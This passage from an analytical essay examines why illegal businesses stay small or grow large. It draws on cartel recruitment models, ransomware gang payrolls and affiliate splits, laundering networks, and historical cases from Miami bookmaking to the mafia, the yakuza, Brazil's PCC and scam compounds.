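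Much of the work is also dull. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020) used interviews and forum posts to study the people who keep illegal services running. These services include booters, which sell attacks that knock websites or game players offline. Someone has to maintain the servers, answer customers' complaints and find a new host when the old one shuts the service down. People who had come to hacking for excitement or status ended up doing tedious office work, often for little money, and some burned out and quit.

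Young hackers may work for low pay while they are having fun or making a name for themselves. Answering complaints is dull and wins nobody's admiration, so the employer has to rely more on money. Some groups, such as the ransomware gang Conti, have paid regular salaries.

### How many people do Mexico's cartels recruit?

Mexico's cartels seem to have overcome many of these problems. They keep operating even though they lose many members each year to killings and arrests. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope used those losses to estimate how many people the cartels employ (*Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, *Science*, September 2023).

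They modeled 150 cartels. If cartel i has Cᵢ members and all cartels together have C, then its size changes at the rate

ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θ Σ SᵢⱼCᵢCⱼ − ωCᵢ².

The first term is recruitment, which grows with cartel size because existing members bring in new ones. The second is arrests, which the model divides among cartels by size. The third is deaths in fights with other cartels, where Sᵢⱼ measures how strongly two cartels are in conflict. The last term, called saturation, covers people who drop out and the internal disputes that affect large groups most.

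Researchers estimate that Mexico's cartels grew from 115,000 members in 2012 to 175,000 in 2022, with a range of 160,000 to 185,000 for the later figure. In 2021, they estimate, the cartels recruited 19,300 people and lost 6,500 to conflict and 5,700 to arrest. Nobody knows how many of the country's murder victims and prisoners belonged to cartels, so the researchers assumed that members accounted for 10% of people killed or missing and 5% of those imprisoned. They then chose model values that reproduced these losses as closely as possible.

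The study also concluded that the cartels would collapse unless they recruited at least 350 to 370 people a week. That threshold is puzzling, because the study estimated that the cartels recruited 19,300 people that year, or about 370 a week, and grew by roughly 7,000 members. Replacing the members they lost to conflict and arrest would have taken only about 235 recruits a week.

These totals cover many separate groups. The largest cartel, Jalisco Nueva Generación, had 17.9% of the members, or about 31,000 people, and most of the others were small local groups. It is also unclear whom the totals include. Caulkins and colleagues point out that many people work in the drug trade only briefly or part-time, and that a count might or might not include the farmers who grow poppies.

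Prieto-Curiel and colleagues then used the model to compare two policies. If the state doubled arrests, weekly cartel deaths would still rise by 8% by 2027 and membership by 6%. If it halved recruitment, deaths would fall by 25% and membership by 11%.

### Doubts about the estimate

Caulkins and colleagues welcomed the study as the first systematic estimate of cartel employment but questioned whether it could establish the total. If cartel members made up twice the assumed share of deaths and imprisonments, every cartel could be twice as large and the model would work much as before. The study's range comes from changing the assumed losses by only about a fifth, so the true uncertainty is probably much wider.

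Rojas (2023) made a similar point about recruits in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*. A force of 100,000 that recruits 1% of its size replaces as many people as a force of 50,000 that recruits 2%, so researchers can't distinguish the two from data on losses alone. Rojas also objected that the model needs 22,350 numbers to describe conflict between pairs of cartels. The researchers calculated these with a formula based on rivalries and alliances, and Rojas thought both the formula and its data were weak.

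The study ranked the cartels as Mexico's fifth-largest employer. Rojas replied that the ranking left out the public sector, which employs more than half a million teachers. If the estimate of 175,000 cartel workers is right, they make up about three of every 1,000 workers in Mexico.

The policy results depend on the model's assumption that cartels recruit at a fixed rate, but a real cartel that was short of people could offer higher wages. Caulkins and colleagues calculated that a 1% rise in American retail drug prices could bring in about $1.5 billion a year, enough to pay each of 175,000 members more than $8,500, almost as much as Mexico's average output per person. Cartels could also use fewer workers. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese producers sent fentanyl to the United States largely by post and parcel services, which presumably took very little labour.

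Prison may also be a weak deterrent for people who already accept a high risk of death. The study's figures imply that about 3.7% of cartel members die or disappear in conflicts each year. One estimate put the rate in the Washington drug trade at 1.4% in the mid-1980s, when the city's crack market was near its height. Caulkins and colleagues thought that even doubling or tripling the risk of prison might not change many recruits' decisions.

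The model also does little to explain why criminal groups stop growing. It assumes that large cartels lose members to internal disputes, so its results are not evidence that they do.

### Outbidding the cartels

A later study, *Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025), gave more attention to pay. It modeled a potential recruit who weighs the cartel's wage and the risk of prison or death against lawful wages and government benefits. Cartels also force some people to work for them, as scam compounds in Southeast Asia do.

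Researchers assumed that an average cartel member earns $13,000 a year, about 3.5 times what an average Mexican worker earns, or about $9,300 more. They based this on cartels' social media job ads and interviews with a former cartel hitman. Chicago's gang foot soldiers faced a higher risk of death, roughly 7% a year, yet earned less than the minimum wage. Danger alone therefore does not determine pay, though some cartel ads may promise more than recruits receive.

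Mexico spends $8.84 billion a year on social programs for 10.7 million people whom cartels might recruit, or about $832 each, and $9.88 billion on security. According to the model, moving the money used against the two largest cartels into social programs would cut recruitment by only about 6% and end arrests of their members. Moving the social money into security would raise those arrests by 120% but increase recruitment by 26%. The current split is close to the best one, which would reduce the total cost of violence and of fighting it by only 0.8% over 30 years, and both cartels would still grow.

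With no limit on spending, the best plan would give each recipient about $2,600 a year. Security spending would rise from 7.2 to about 16 times its current level within a decade. Killings between the two cartels would fall by half in three years. The plan would both reduce recruitment and increase arrests, as Rojas had argued the government should. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in the earlier paper's title that reducing recruitment is "the only way".

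The 2025 model also lets cartels raise wages to compete with social programs. Higher wages cut into their profits, so their most profitable size shrinks. This partly answers the objection from Caulkins and colleagues, but nobody has measured how strongly benefits discourage people from joining. The researchers assumed that recruitment would fall to a thousandth of its usual rate if benefits were worth twice a cartel's wage, and used this to estimate the effect of much smaller payments. They also started from the disputed total of 175,000.

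Prieto-Curiel still considers recruitment the priority. He has since told AS/COA, an organization that follows Latin American affairs, that Mexico should reduce it with targeted social and rehabilitation programs and penalties for people who enlist.

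## Does working online remove the limits?

Ransomware gangs are a good test of whether working online removes the limits on illegal businesses. They use software that scrambles a victim's files, then demand a ransom for a tool that restores them. Most also steal data and threaten to publish it. The software costs nothing to copy, and the victims can be in almost any country. Mexico's cartels need thousands of recruits partly because they have to move drugs and fight for territory, and ransomware gangs do neither.

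Software is free to copy, which should favour large gangs. Suppose a gang pays its programmers $150,000 a month. Their work costs $15,000 per attack if criminals use the software in ten attacks a month, but only $150 if they use it in 1,000. If nothing else mattered, one gang would eventually take over the whole trade.

### Buying services instead of hiring

Many gangs use an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. One group, the operator, writes the software and runs the websites where victims negotiate. Other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. According to Gray, Manatova and colleagues in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, the standard split gives the affiliate 80% and the operator 20%, though the terms vary between gangs.

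Affiliates can buy most of what they need. Access brokers break into company networks and sell access to them. The tracing firm Chainalysis found about $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, because so much cheap access was for sale. "Bulletproof" hosting companies rent servers to criminals, and professional launderers handle the ransom.

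Suppose an affiliate buys access to 20 companies for about $8,800, and only one pays, a ransom of $100,000. The operator takes $20,000. If a launderer charges 5% of the remaining $80,000, the affiliate keeps about $67,000 after the cost of access, without employing anyone. Coase expected a business to hire people when buying on the market costs more than managing them, so an affiliate who can buy what he needs this cheaply has little reason to hire.

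The operator and the affiliate still have to trust each other to share the money. In most programs the victim pays the operator, who could keep the affiliate's share. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, let affiliates collect the ransom themselves, but only its administrator could unlock the victim's files, and he waited until he had received his 20%. The locked files secured his payment, like the hostages some cocaine suppliers take. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) traced 19 addresses that had received ransoms and found that 16 soon passed on 19% to 20% of the money to an address LockBit controlled.

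This arrangement also makes growth less dangerous. An affiliate may know the operator only by a nickname, so he can tell the police less than an employee who works in the same office could. But the operator's servers hold records of every affiliate, and anyone who breaks into them can expose the whole program.

### Conti's payroll

Conti, one of the most successful gangs of 2020 and 2021, employed far more people than this model requires. After it declared support for the Russian government during the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal messages. They show that the gang had 62 salaried employees on July 18, 2021 and 87 by July 30, according to the news site Krebs on Security (2022). Most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, paid in bitcoin on the 1st and 15th. Conti had a human resources department, and its employees worked five days a week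 in staggered shifts so that someone was always on duty.

*Money Over Morals* (2023) quotes messages in which one Conti manager listed teams totalling 81 people, with a payroll of $146,294 a month. His teams were only part of the gang. Conti also hired openly, which most illegal businesses cannot do, by advertising ordinary technical jobs on Russian employment sites. Recruiters told some applicants they would be testing the security of big clients. Some employees did not know what their employer did and wondered why it paid them in cryptocurrency.

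The Conti gang had trouble managing so many people. The work was repetitive and many low-level employees quit. Rival gangs approached some senior employees. Conti also dismissed many employees at once after breaches of its own security. Staff often had to beg managers to pay for servers and web addresses, and Conti sometimes lost control of computers it had infected because someone had forgotten to pay a bill.

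*Money Over Morals* traced $77.9 million in confirmed and likely ransoms to Conti and $31.2 million in expenses, mostly salaries. If affiliates had taken 80% of the ransoms, Conti's share would have been about $16 million, half of what it spent. Conti must therefore have kept a larger share or had income the researchers did not find. Chainalysis traced $180 million in ransoms to Conti for 2021 alone.

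Conti shut down in May 2022, but many of its members kept working together. One team became a gang called Royal, later renamed BlackSuit, according to Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025). Others had already formed Black Basta in April.

### Black Basta's boss and his staff

Black Basta's leader, known as Tramp, had been a manager at Conti. About 200,000 Black Basta messages leaked in February 2025 show that he kept an office in Moscow and had the final say on how much to demand from victims.

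Pay was very unequal. Callers who pressed victims to pay got about $5 for each answered call. A negotiator apparently received a salary plus 1% of each ransom. The man who managed the gang's servers got about $133,000 from a single ransom of $1.3 million, which would have taken a caller more than 26,000 answered calls to earn.

The payments also show why a gang might prefer to use its own people. When an outside affiliate carried out the attack, Tramp received about 20% of the ransom. When his own people carried out an attack that brought in nearly $6 million, he passed about 40% to another member to share out and apparently kept the rest. Employing attackers could therefore triple his share, though he also had to pay salaries and run an office.

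By the time the messages leaked, Black Basta had not listed a new victim for a month. The leaker accused Tramp of putting his own profits ahead of the group, and said some members had taken ransoms without supplying working tools. Members left for other gangs, including Cactus, according to Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*. The leaker also claimed to have released the messages because Black Basta had attacked Russian banks, but analysts at the security companies Intel 471 and Trellix found no evidence of such attacks.

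### LockBit after the police raid

LockBit accounted for 20% to 30% of the victims that gangs named on their websites until February 2024, when police from several countries seized its servers. In May 2024 the authorities named and sanctioned the man they believed was its administrator. He started again that December with a cheaper program, which let people join for $777 without vetting.

Someone leaked the new program's database in May 2025. It covered a little over four months and had 75 user accounts, only ten of which had earned a ransom. Gray and colleagues found that 18 victims had paid a total of $2.46 million, and that one payment made up 86% of it. The administrator's commissions came to about $466,000, or $108,000 a month, which would not have covered the payroll of the Conti manager's teams.

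Gray and colleagues calculate that 54% of LockBit's attacks led to a payment before the police action and 11.5% afterwards. The first figure is doubtful. They interpret British police data as showing 80 payments from 148 attacks, but LockBit's website listed 1,876 victims in the same period. They also give 80 as the number of affiliates who were paid, so the police were probably counting affiliates instead of attacks. If so, 41% of affiliates earned a ransom before the police action and 13% afterwards. Even this comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because the earlier affiliates had about two years to obtain a ransom and the later ones had four months.

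The records also show how easily affiliates can change gangs. Castaño and colleagues describe a victim who was confused to find himself negotiating with LockBit after another gang, RansomHub, had attacked him. The affiliate had switched gangs and brought the victim's data along.

### More victims, less money

Ransomware victims paid about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, according to Chainalysis, even though gangs claimed 50% more victims. The share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Up to 85 groups were active.

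The fall in payments may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. It first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million. If the 2025 figure grows by the same proportion, it will reach $900 million.

The rise in victims is also hard to interpret, because gangs mostly use their websites to name victims who have not paid. Suppose gangs carry out 1,000 attacks and name everyone who refuses to pay. If 63% pay, the gangs name 370 victims. If only 29% pay, they name 710, nearly twice as many from the same number of attacks. Gangs can also invent victims or list old ones again.

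The websites are more useful for comparing gangs. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 51 active groups in early 2024 and 85 in the third quarter of 2025. The ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 68% to 57%. By the first quarter of 2026, that share had risen to 71% and the number of groups had fallen to 71. Qilin, the largest, named 338 victims, more than the smallest 50 groups combined. LockBit re-emerged in fourth place with 163, though Check Point Research said some of these might be recycled or fictional.

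The concentration did not last. By the third quarter of 2026, the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of all victims, the lowest share on record, according to *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026). *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026), which draws on the same Check Point data, reports a record total of 2,830 victims. Groups outside the top ten named about 610 victims in the first quarter and more than 1,400 in the third, accounting for all of the growth. By then, Qilin was competing for the lead with a newer gang, The Gentlemen, according to *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026).

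### Why no gang stays on top

Police action clearly hurt LockBit, whose revenue fell by almost 80%, but it does not explain why the trade as a whole became more or less concentrated. Check Point Research attributed the trade's concentration in early 2026 to affiliates who joined the surviving gangs after police broke up their old ones. But affiliates can also start their own gangs, which makes the trade less concentrated.

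Police have also gone after the places where gangs recruit. In May 2021 a ransomware gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and President Biden threatened to act against such gangs. Three large criminal forums then banned ransomware advertising to avoid attention. The former leader of the Babuk gang started a new forum, soon renamed RAMP, where gangs could keep recruiting. Conti advertised there in 2021, and LockBit launched the latest version of its ransomware there in September 2025.

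The FBI seized RAMP in January 2026. Gangs named 732 victims that month, 684 in February, 706 in March, and an average of more than 940 a month from July to September. The seizure may have made it harder for newcomers to find a gang to work with, but it did not cause a lasting fall in the number of victims.

Leaked code better explains why free copying has not produced a monopoly. In September 2022 someone leaked the program that LockBit's affiliates used to create their ransomware, and people outside LockBit began using it. A few months later, LockBit released a version containing leaked Conti code. Once code is public, rivals can copy it for free, so the gang that paid for it loses most of its advantage. However, this code was available throughout the period from 2024 through 2026, so the leaks cannot explain why concentration rose and then fell.

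The number of gangs has grown since May 2026, even though fewer victims have paid. Check Point Research suggested that month that falling payments could drive out the smaller gangs. Starting a gang may now cost so little that a few successes are enough to attract newcomers.

A well-known name helps a gang convince victims that paying will get their files back. A large gang that expects to stay in business therefore has good reason to supply decryption tools that work, while a small one may not bother. Ransomware from a group called Obscura had a fault that permanently destroyed any file over one gigabyte, even if the victim paid.

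Reputation helps a gang less when it is selling silence about stolen data. A victim can test a decryption tool on a few files first but cannot check that every copy of the data is gone. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) used a leak from one extortion group to argue against such payments. If other companies accept that argument, even a famous gang will find silence harder to sell.

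A famous name also draws police attention and sanctions, and it does not stop affiliates from leaving. The founder of The Gentlemen was a Qilin affiliate who left after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. His new gang named 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026, about half as many as Qilin. He already had the skills and access to thousands of compromised devices, so he could start a large operation quickly. I think the best explanation for why leading gangs struggle to stay ahead is that experienced affiliates can easily leave.

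### What Russia tolerates

Conti and Black Basta could run offices and payrolls partly because they worked in Russia. An Intel 471 analyst told Communications of the ACM that Russia lets such gangs operate as long as they do not cause trouble at home, and expects them to help its intelligence agencies when asked. Officials can also use raids and audits to make criminals pay for protection. Tramp claimed in a message that he had long been bribing officers of two Russian intelligence services.

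Gangs take the condition seriously. Black Basta also avoided China, which its members considered a friendly country. When LockBit's affiliates attacked a Russian organization and a Russian-speaking victim, the administrator offered them free decryption and blamed an infiltrator, though the victims said the decryption tools did not work.

Gang members also knew that Russia might stop tolerating them. After Black Basta attacked Ascension, an American hospital network, in May 2024, the gang's negotiator worried that a patient might die. He recalled that Russia had cracked down on ransomware gangs after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and feared it might hand members over to the United States as part of a deal over Ukraine.

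Protection was also weaker abroad. Armenian police arrested the man believed to be Tramp in June 2024, though he was back in Moscow within days. In January 2026 Interpol put him on its wanted list. By then he was running another gang, Devman, whose websites were all offline by early February.

It is therefore hard to tell how much of Conti's size came from working online. A gang of programmers in a country that wanted to arrest them could still buy services and find victims abroad, but it would take a much bigger risk by putting dozens of people on a payroll.

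### Laundering as a service

Some of the largest businesses in online crime sell services to other criminals. Chinese-language money laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of the more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency that criminals laundered in 2025. These are Chainalysis estimates, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The networks grew from a handful of active cryptocurrency wallets a few years earlier to nearly 1,800 in 2025.

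Another tracing firm, TRM Labs, put the networks' total at more than $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*. That is more than Chainalysis's figure for all cryptocurrency laundering, so the two firms must be counting different things. Both figures measure money that passed through the networks, not the launderers' income.

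All the ransoms Chainalysis found in 2025 equal only about 5% of its lower figure for the Chinese-language laundering networks. The networks can grow because they also serve scammers and drug traffickers and do not depend on any one gang. Ransomware gangs have other ways to launder money. LockBit's affiliates, for example, sent much of theirs to ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges.

A gang that pays others to launder its money does not need its own couriers or front companies. But shutting down one large launderer or hosting company, like shutting down an escrow site, can disrupt many criminals at once. In 2025 the United States and European countries sanctioned or charged the people behind several such services.

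### People, turnover and harm

Working online has increased the turnover of illegal businesses more than their headcount. Conti had 87 salaried employees, many more than a New York bookmaker's handful of clerks, but no more than a medium-sized company would have. Extortion has no lawful equivalent, so we cannot say how large Conti would have been if its trade were legal. Headcount also depends on whether we count affiliates as part of the business. LockBit had 194 affiliates before the police raid, but they chose their own victims and could leave at any time, much like the collectors who took bets for New York's numbers banks.

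The internet has not reliably made these businesses last longer either. Conti operated for about two years and Black Basta for less than three. LockBit started in 2019 and has lasted much longer, though the police raid left it far weaker for a time.

The amount of money taken in rose much more. Victims paid Conti $180 million in 2021, or about $2 million for each salaried employee, though affiliates took part of it. An entire New York numbers bank took in about $2 million a year in bets, in 1970s dollars.

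The internet's largest effect has been to increase the harm a small group can do. In May 2021 Conti attacked Ireland's public health service, which had to cancel many outpatient appointments and took four months to restore its systems fully, at an estimated cost of more than $600 million. The 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total that Chainalysis found ransomware victims had paid in ransoms that year.

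## How did some criminal organizations grow very large?

With 87 salaried employees, Conti was large for a ransomware gang, but Sicily's Cosa Nostra has had thousands of members, and Japan's yakuza once had more than 180,000. If illegality usually keeps businesses small, something must have allowed these organizations to grow. Reuter thought a police force with no rivals could make such growth possible, and his main example was bookmaking in Miami.

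### A monopoly that the police protected

In 1944 five Miami bookmakers stopped competing and formed the S. and G. Syndicate. The Kefauver Committee (1951) described it from testimony and the syndicate's own books, which are better evidence than the unchecked claims the committee collected about other cities. By 1948 the syndicate controlled betting at 200 hotels and took $26.5 million in bets. The partners reported a net income of $466,504, but the committee calculated that they must have made more than $2 million.

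The syndicate worked much like a franchise. Just under 200 bookmakers dealt with it, each making his own arrangement with a hotel and hiring his own staff. Each bookmaker phoned his bets to a branch office, and the syndicate gave him cash if he lost more than he took in. He and the syndicate split the profit equally, and out of his half he paid at least $75 a week for racing news and another $50 to $75 for expenses. One bookmaker said the expenses were really protection money, which the syndicate's partners denied. The syndicate therefore had a large turnover without putting 200 bookmakers and their clerks on its payroll.

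Between 1944 and 1950, syndicate bookmakers paid fines but never went to jail. Their competitors had more trouble. When a New York gambler won the betting concession at the Roney Plaza hotel, the city's one-man vice squad, Pat Perdue, urged the hotel's owner to give it to the syndicate instead. The owner refused, and Perdue raided the hotel with great publicity. A syndicate bookmaker had the concession the next season.

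Reuter's National Institute of Justice essay explains why corrupt police might prefer to sell protection to a single large customer. Suppose ten competing bookmakers each make 20,000 a year, while one with no competitors could make 400,000 by offering worse odds. If the police protect all ten, they can collect at most 200,000 in bribes. If they protect one and raid the others, they can collect up to 400,000.

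The economist Thomas Schelling had analysed Miami in similar terms. In *CRIME and ECONOMICS*, he argued more generally that a criminal monopoly needs some law enforcement, but not too much. No gang could monopolize cigarette sales to minors, because any adult can buy a pack and pass it on. If the police enforce a ban just enough to keep most sellers out, whoever they leave alone can charge high prices.

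The Miami syndicate lost its advantage when a second authority arrived. In January 1949 an investigator appointed by Florida's new governor began raiding bookmakers, and neither he nor the sheriff could recall a raid on anyone outside the syndicate. At about the same time, a wire service controlled by Al Capone's old gang stopped sending the syndicate racing results, forcing it to close for about two weeks. The raids stopped and the service resumed after the partners admitted Harry Russell, a Chicago man with links to the gang. Russell reportedly paid $20,000 for a full share, and a few months later the partners paid the same amount for a boat owned by the gang's alleged leader.

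### Why overlapping agencies make this harder

In 1950 only the city police were responsible for enforcing New York's gambling laws. By 1970 the FBI could investigate interstate betting and any operation that took in more than $2,000 a day, and federal tax investigators and a state commission also had jurisdiction.

Suppose each of these three agencies has a 20% chance of catching the favoured bookmaker in a given year, and that he loses the year's profit if caught. He has a 51% chance of escaping all three, so his expected profit falls from 400,000 to about 205,000. If the other agencies ignore small bookmakers, he can no longer pay the police much more than ten small bookmakers could together.

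The police also take a bigger risk when they favour one operator, because the competitors they raid may tell another agency about the bribes. The operator may do the same if he is caught, and a large operator is the most likely target. Reuter concluded that corrupt police might therefore go after the largest operators, and that corruption could break up a market instead of concentrating it. He added that this was uncertain, because police who want many arrests may prefer easier targets.

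Mexico shows that police favour can also shape the drug trade. In 1996 the government put General Gutiérrez Rebollo in charge of its fight against drugs, partly because he had led important drug busts. Skaperdas (2001) recounts in *The political economy of organized crime* that the general turned out to be working for the Juárez cartel, and that the busts had targeted its rival in Tijuana.

### Selling protection

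Some criminal organizations supply the enforcement that other criminals lack. In *Sicilian Mafia*, Gambetta (1993) treated the mafia as an industry that sells private protection. In Skaperdas's general theory, which is based on the same idea, gangs and mafias resemble primitive states more than ordinary firms.

Protection is cheaper to provide on a large scale, because a gang that already guards one house can guard the house next door for little extra. If ten men can watch a street whether 20 or 100 shops pay for them, guarding each shop costs a fifth as much when 100 pay. Shops do not necessarily pay less, because rival gangs compete by fighting rather than by lowering prices. A gang that wins a neighbourhood can charge what it likes, and can also sell drugs or other goods there.

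A protection seller such as a mafia also benefits from being well known, because its reputation makes its threats believable. A heroin dealer's fame mainly helps the police. By the 1960s the American Mafia had mostly stopped running gambling and loansharking itself and was selling services to the people who did. A bookmaker could pay a mafioso to keep other gangsters away and make customers settle their debts.

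Skaperdas expected such groups to appear where the state provides little enforcement because of distance, revolution, distrust of the police or a ban on something people want. Neighbours find it hard to organize their own protection and would have to fight an armed gang to provide it. In *Organised Crime in Italy*, Paoli objected that Gambetta's account overemphasizes protection and relies on a very selective reading of the sources. Mafias have also traded for their own profit, sought public contracts and influenced elections.

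### Sicily

The origins of the Sicilian Mafia are a fairly good test of the theory, because the state was weak across the island but the mafia was active only in some places. Pavlov and Sardell (2021) review the research in *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*. Land reforms between 1812 and 1863 increased the number of landowners from 2,000 to 20,000. Banditry rose, and the island usually had fewer than 350 policemen, or one for every 28 square miles.

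The great estates had kept private armies. Bandiera argues, as earlier writers did, that the breakup of the estates left their armed men free to sell protection to the new owners. In Bandiera's model, each owner who pays makes his neighbours more likely to be robbed, so eventually they all pay.

In the mid-1880s the mafia was present in about half of the areas with mostly small and medium landholdings, and was much less active where estates were large. One study found it concentrated where farmers grew oranges and lemons. Lemons were about 30 times as profitable as grapes or olives and harder to protect from thieves. Another study found that sulphur mines strongly predicted mafia activity around 1900. Poor areas often had little mafia activity even where bandits were common, so the mafia needed something valuable to protect as well as a weak state. These studies don't explain how large the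 mafia became.

By the mid-1990s Cosa Nostra had an estimated 3,500 members, according to *The Decline of the Italian Mafia*. They belonged to separate families rather than a single firm. Centro Impastato's *Mafia and Mafia-type organizations in Italy* describes families of ten to 100 men, each named after the village or city quarter it controlled. From the 1950s the families also had higher bodies to coordinate their affairs.

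In *Mafia Organizations*, Catino calls this arrangement a federation of clans. The higher bodies settle disputes and make rules but do not tell the families how to run their businesses. Catino found that Italian mafias with such bodies committed fewer murders overall but killed more judges, politicians and other prominent people. These mafias could stop their own members from fighting and agree on outside enemies.

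The mafia therefore partly replaced courts with its own rules and punishments, but it also depended on help from people in lawful positions. Without that help, Catino writes, it would be "very small beer indeed". Schneider (2018) likewise considers close ties with parts of the state a feature of every powerful mafia. After the murders of Falcone and Borsellino in 1992, Italy jailed many mafia leaders and dissolved hundreds of local governments that mafias had influenced. Catino (2020), in *Italian organized crime since 1950*, describes Cosa Nostra as weaker but not finished.

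### The yakuza

Japan's yakuza could operate openly. Catino notes that, unlike other mafias, they have had offices with known addresses. The large syndicates are federations of gangs. Much like a franchisee, an affiliated gang runs its own businesses, pays dues to the gang above it and benefits from the syndicate's name.

Before 1992 the yakuza worked closely with legitimate companies. Property developers hired them to make tenants move out, and the yakuza used what they learned to invest in real estate themselves. Some members bought shares in a company and threatened to reveal its secrets at the shareholders' meeting unless it paid them. In 1991 it emerged that two of Japan's largest stockbrokers, Nomura and Nikko, had helped a yakuza group push up the price of a company's shares. Reuter and Tonry write that the yakuza also provided important services to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party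 for decades.

Japan had working courts, but people still used private enforcers. Pavlov and Sardell cite research that found the yakuza filled gaps in the official system for enforcing contracts and protecting property. The yakuza could also use lawful banks, landlords and brokers, which most illegal businesses have to avoid.

A law that took effect in 1992 let the authorities designate yakuza groups and restrict their demands for money, but did not ban the groups. By late 2011 every prefecture also had rules against businesses dealing with them. Banks and landlords began refusing members, which made it hard for them to open an account or rent an office.

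Japan's National Police Agency counted about 184,000 yakuza members and associates in 1963, 91,000 in 1991, 80,900 in 2009 and 18,800 in 2024. The number fell by 11% in the 18 years before 2009 and by 77% in the 15 years after. This suggests that losing access to ordinary businesses hurt the yakuza more than the 1992 law did. But membership had already halved between 1963 and 1991, so other causes also mattered. Some members may have left only on paper to keep their bank accounts, and some crime has moved to looser groups that the agency doesn't include in its count.

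### Brazil's PCC

The Primeiro Comando da Capital, or PCC, began in 1993 among inmates in São Paulo state, a year after police killed 111 prisoners at the state's Carandiru prison. Brazilian prosecutors have estimated that it has about 40,000 members. In May 2006 it coordinated attacks on police with uprisings in more than 70 prisons. Reuter and Tonry connect the rise of powerful groups in Brazil to the government's failure to provide security in prisons and poor urban areas.

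The PCC supplied some of that security itself. It restricted violence between prisoners, held hearings on disputes and punished people who broke its rules. The group sells drugs, but many members also run their own criminal businesses. It is therefore more like a brotherhood with its own courts than a single company with 40,000 employees.

Prison also gives the PCC influence over people who are still free. Suppose a drug dealer expects a 30% chance of going to prison, and he would pay 10,000 to avoid the harm the PCC could do to him there. He will then pay up to 30% of that, or 3,000, to stay on good terms with the group while he is free. If more policing raises his chance of prison to 60%, he will pay up to 6,000. Arrests usually weaken an illegal business, but they can give a prison gang both recruits and more power over dealers outside.

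The PCC is a difficult case for the idea that large criminal organizations need a tolerant state. Brazil has prosecuted its members for years and moved its top leaders to federal prisons in 2019, yet the group has kept operating. The authorities failed to control the prisons, its original territory, but that is different from choosing to tolerate the group.

### Scam compounds and the Prince Group

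In Southeast Asia, criminals run online investment and romance scams from guarded compounds. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held and forced to carry out such scams. These totals, like the estimate for Mexico's cartels, cover many separate businesses. A compound's owner often rents space to several scam companies and supplies the guards, internet connections and contacts with local officials.

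Forced labour removes some of the usual limits on hiring. A scam company can advertise an ordinary office job abroad, then take the recruit's passport when he arrives. It does not have to pay him extra for risk or loyalty, and he cannot easily go to the police. But the company has to pay for guards and operate where the authorities will not free its workers.

The Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, may show how large such an operation can become. It owned property developments and a bank, and had businesses in more than 30 countries. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiring to commit fraud and launder money. They alleged that the group ran at least ten forced-labour compounds in Cambodia and bribed officials. They also alleged that at one point in 2018 it made more than $30 million a day from scams and related crimes. The United States also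 moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. The Prince Group denied the allegations.

If the prosecutors are right, Chen directed a single criminal group from inside a lawful conglomerate. The group could open bank accounts, sign leases and hire professionals in its companies' names, and its size would not have looked suspicious. Other scammers bought services from outsiders, including merchants on guarantee markets such as Huione.

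Chen had also advised Cambodia's leaders, but this did not protect him indefinitely. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China, and Cambodia's central bank ordered the liquidation of Prince Bank. The group's lawful companies had helped it grow, but they also gave governments assets to freeze and licences to revoke.

### North Korea's hackers

North Korea stole about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 51% more than in 2024, according to Chainalysis. That is about two and a half times what ransomware victims paid that year, by the firm's count. A single theft from the exchange Bybit in February accounted for about $1.5 billion. These figures measure money stolen, and we can infer little from them about how many hackers took part.

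The hackers work for the government, which can train promising students for years because they cannot leave for a better-paid job. It also doesn't need the thefts to cover their costs immediately. A hacker who steals from an exchange abroad has little reason to fear arrest at home. The state also enforces agreements among its employees, so the business needs no substitute for a court.

North Korea's hackers still need outside launderers, including Chinese-language networks, because exchanges and tracing firms try to block stolen cryptocurrency. The hackers work for the state, so they do not need to hide at home, but they still have to hide abroad.

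### The conditions compared

The table compares these cases by form and by the conditions that may have helped them grow. The Prince Group entry is based on the prosecutors' allegations.

| Organization | Form | State tolerance or ownership | Territory | Captive recruits | Very high margins | Who supplied the missing legal services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. and G. Syndicate, 1944–50 | Franchise | Favour from local police | Hotels around Miami | No | No | Police kept rivals out; the syndicate covered losses |
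| Cosa Nostra | Federation | Political allies, to varying degrees | Villages and city quarters | No | In the drug trade | Its own families and coordinating bodies |
| Yakuza before 1992 | Federations with some features of a franchise | Operated openly | Local districts | No | In some trades | The syndicates, with lawful banks and brokers |
| PCC | Brotherhood | Weak control of prisons | Prisons and poor districts | Yes | In the cocaine trade | Its own hearings and punishments |
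| Prince Group | One firm | Officials allegedly bribed | Guarded compounds | Yes | Yes | Guards and its own lawful companies |
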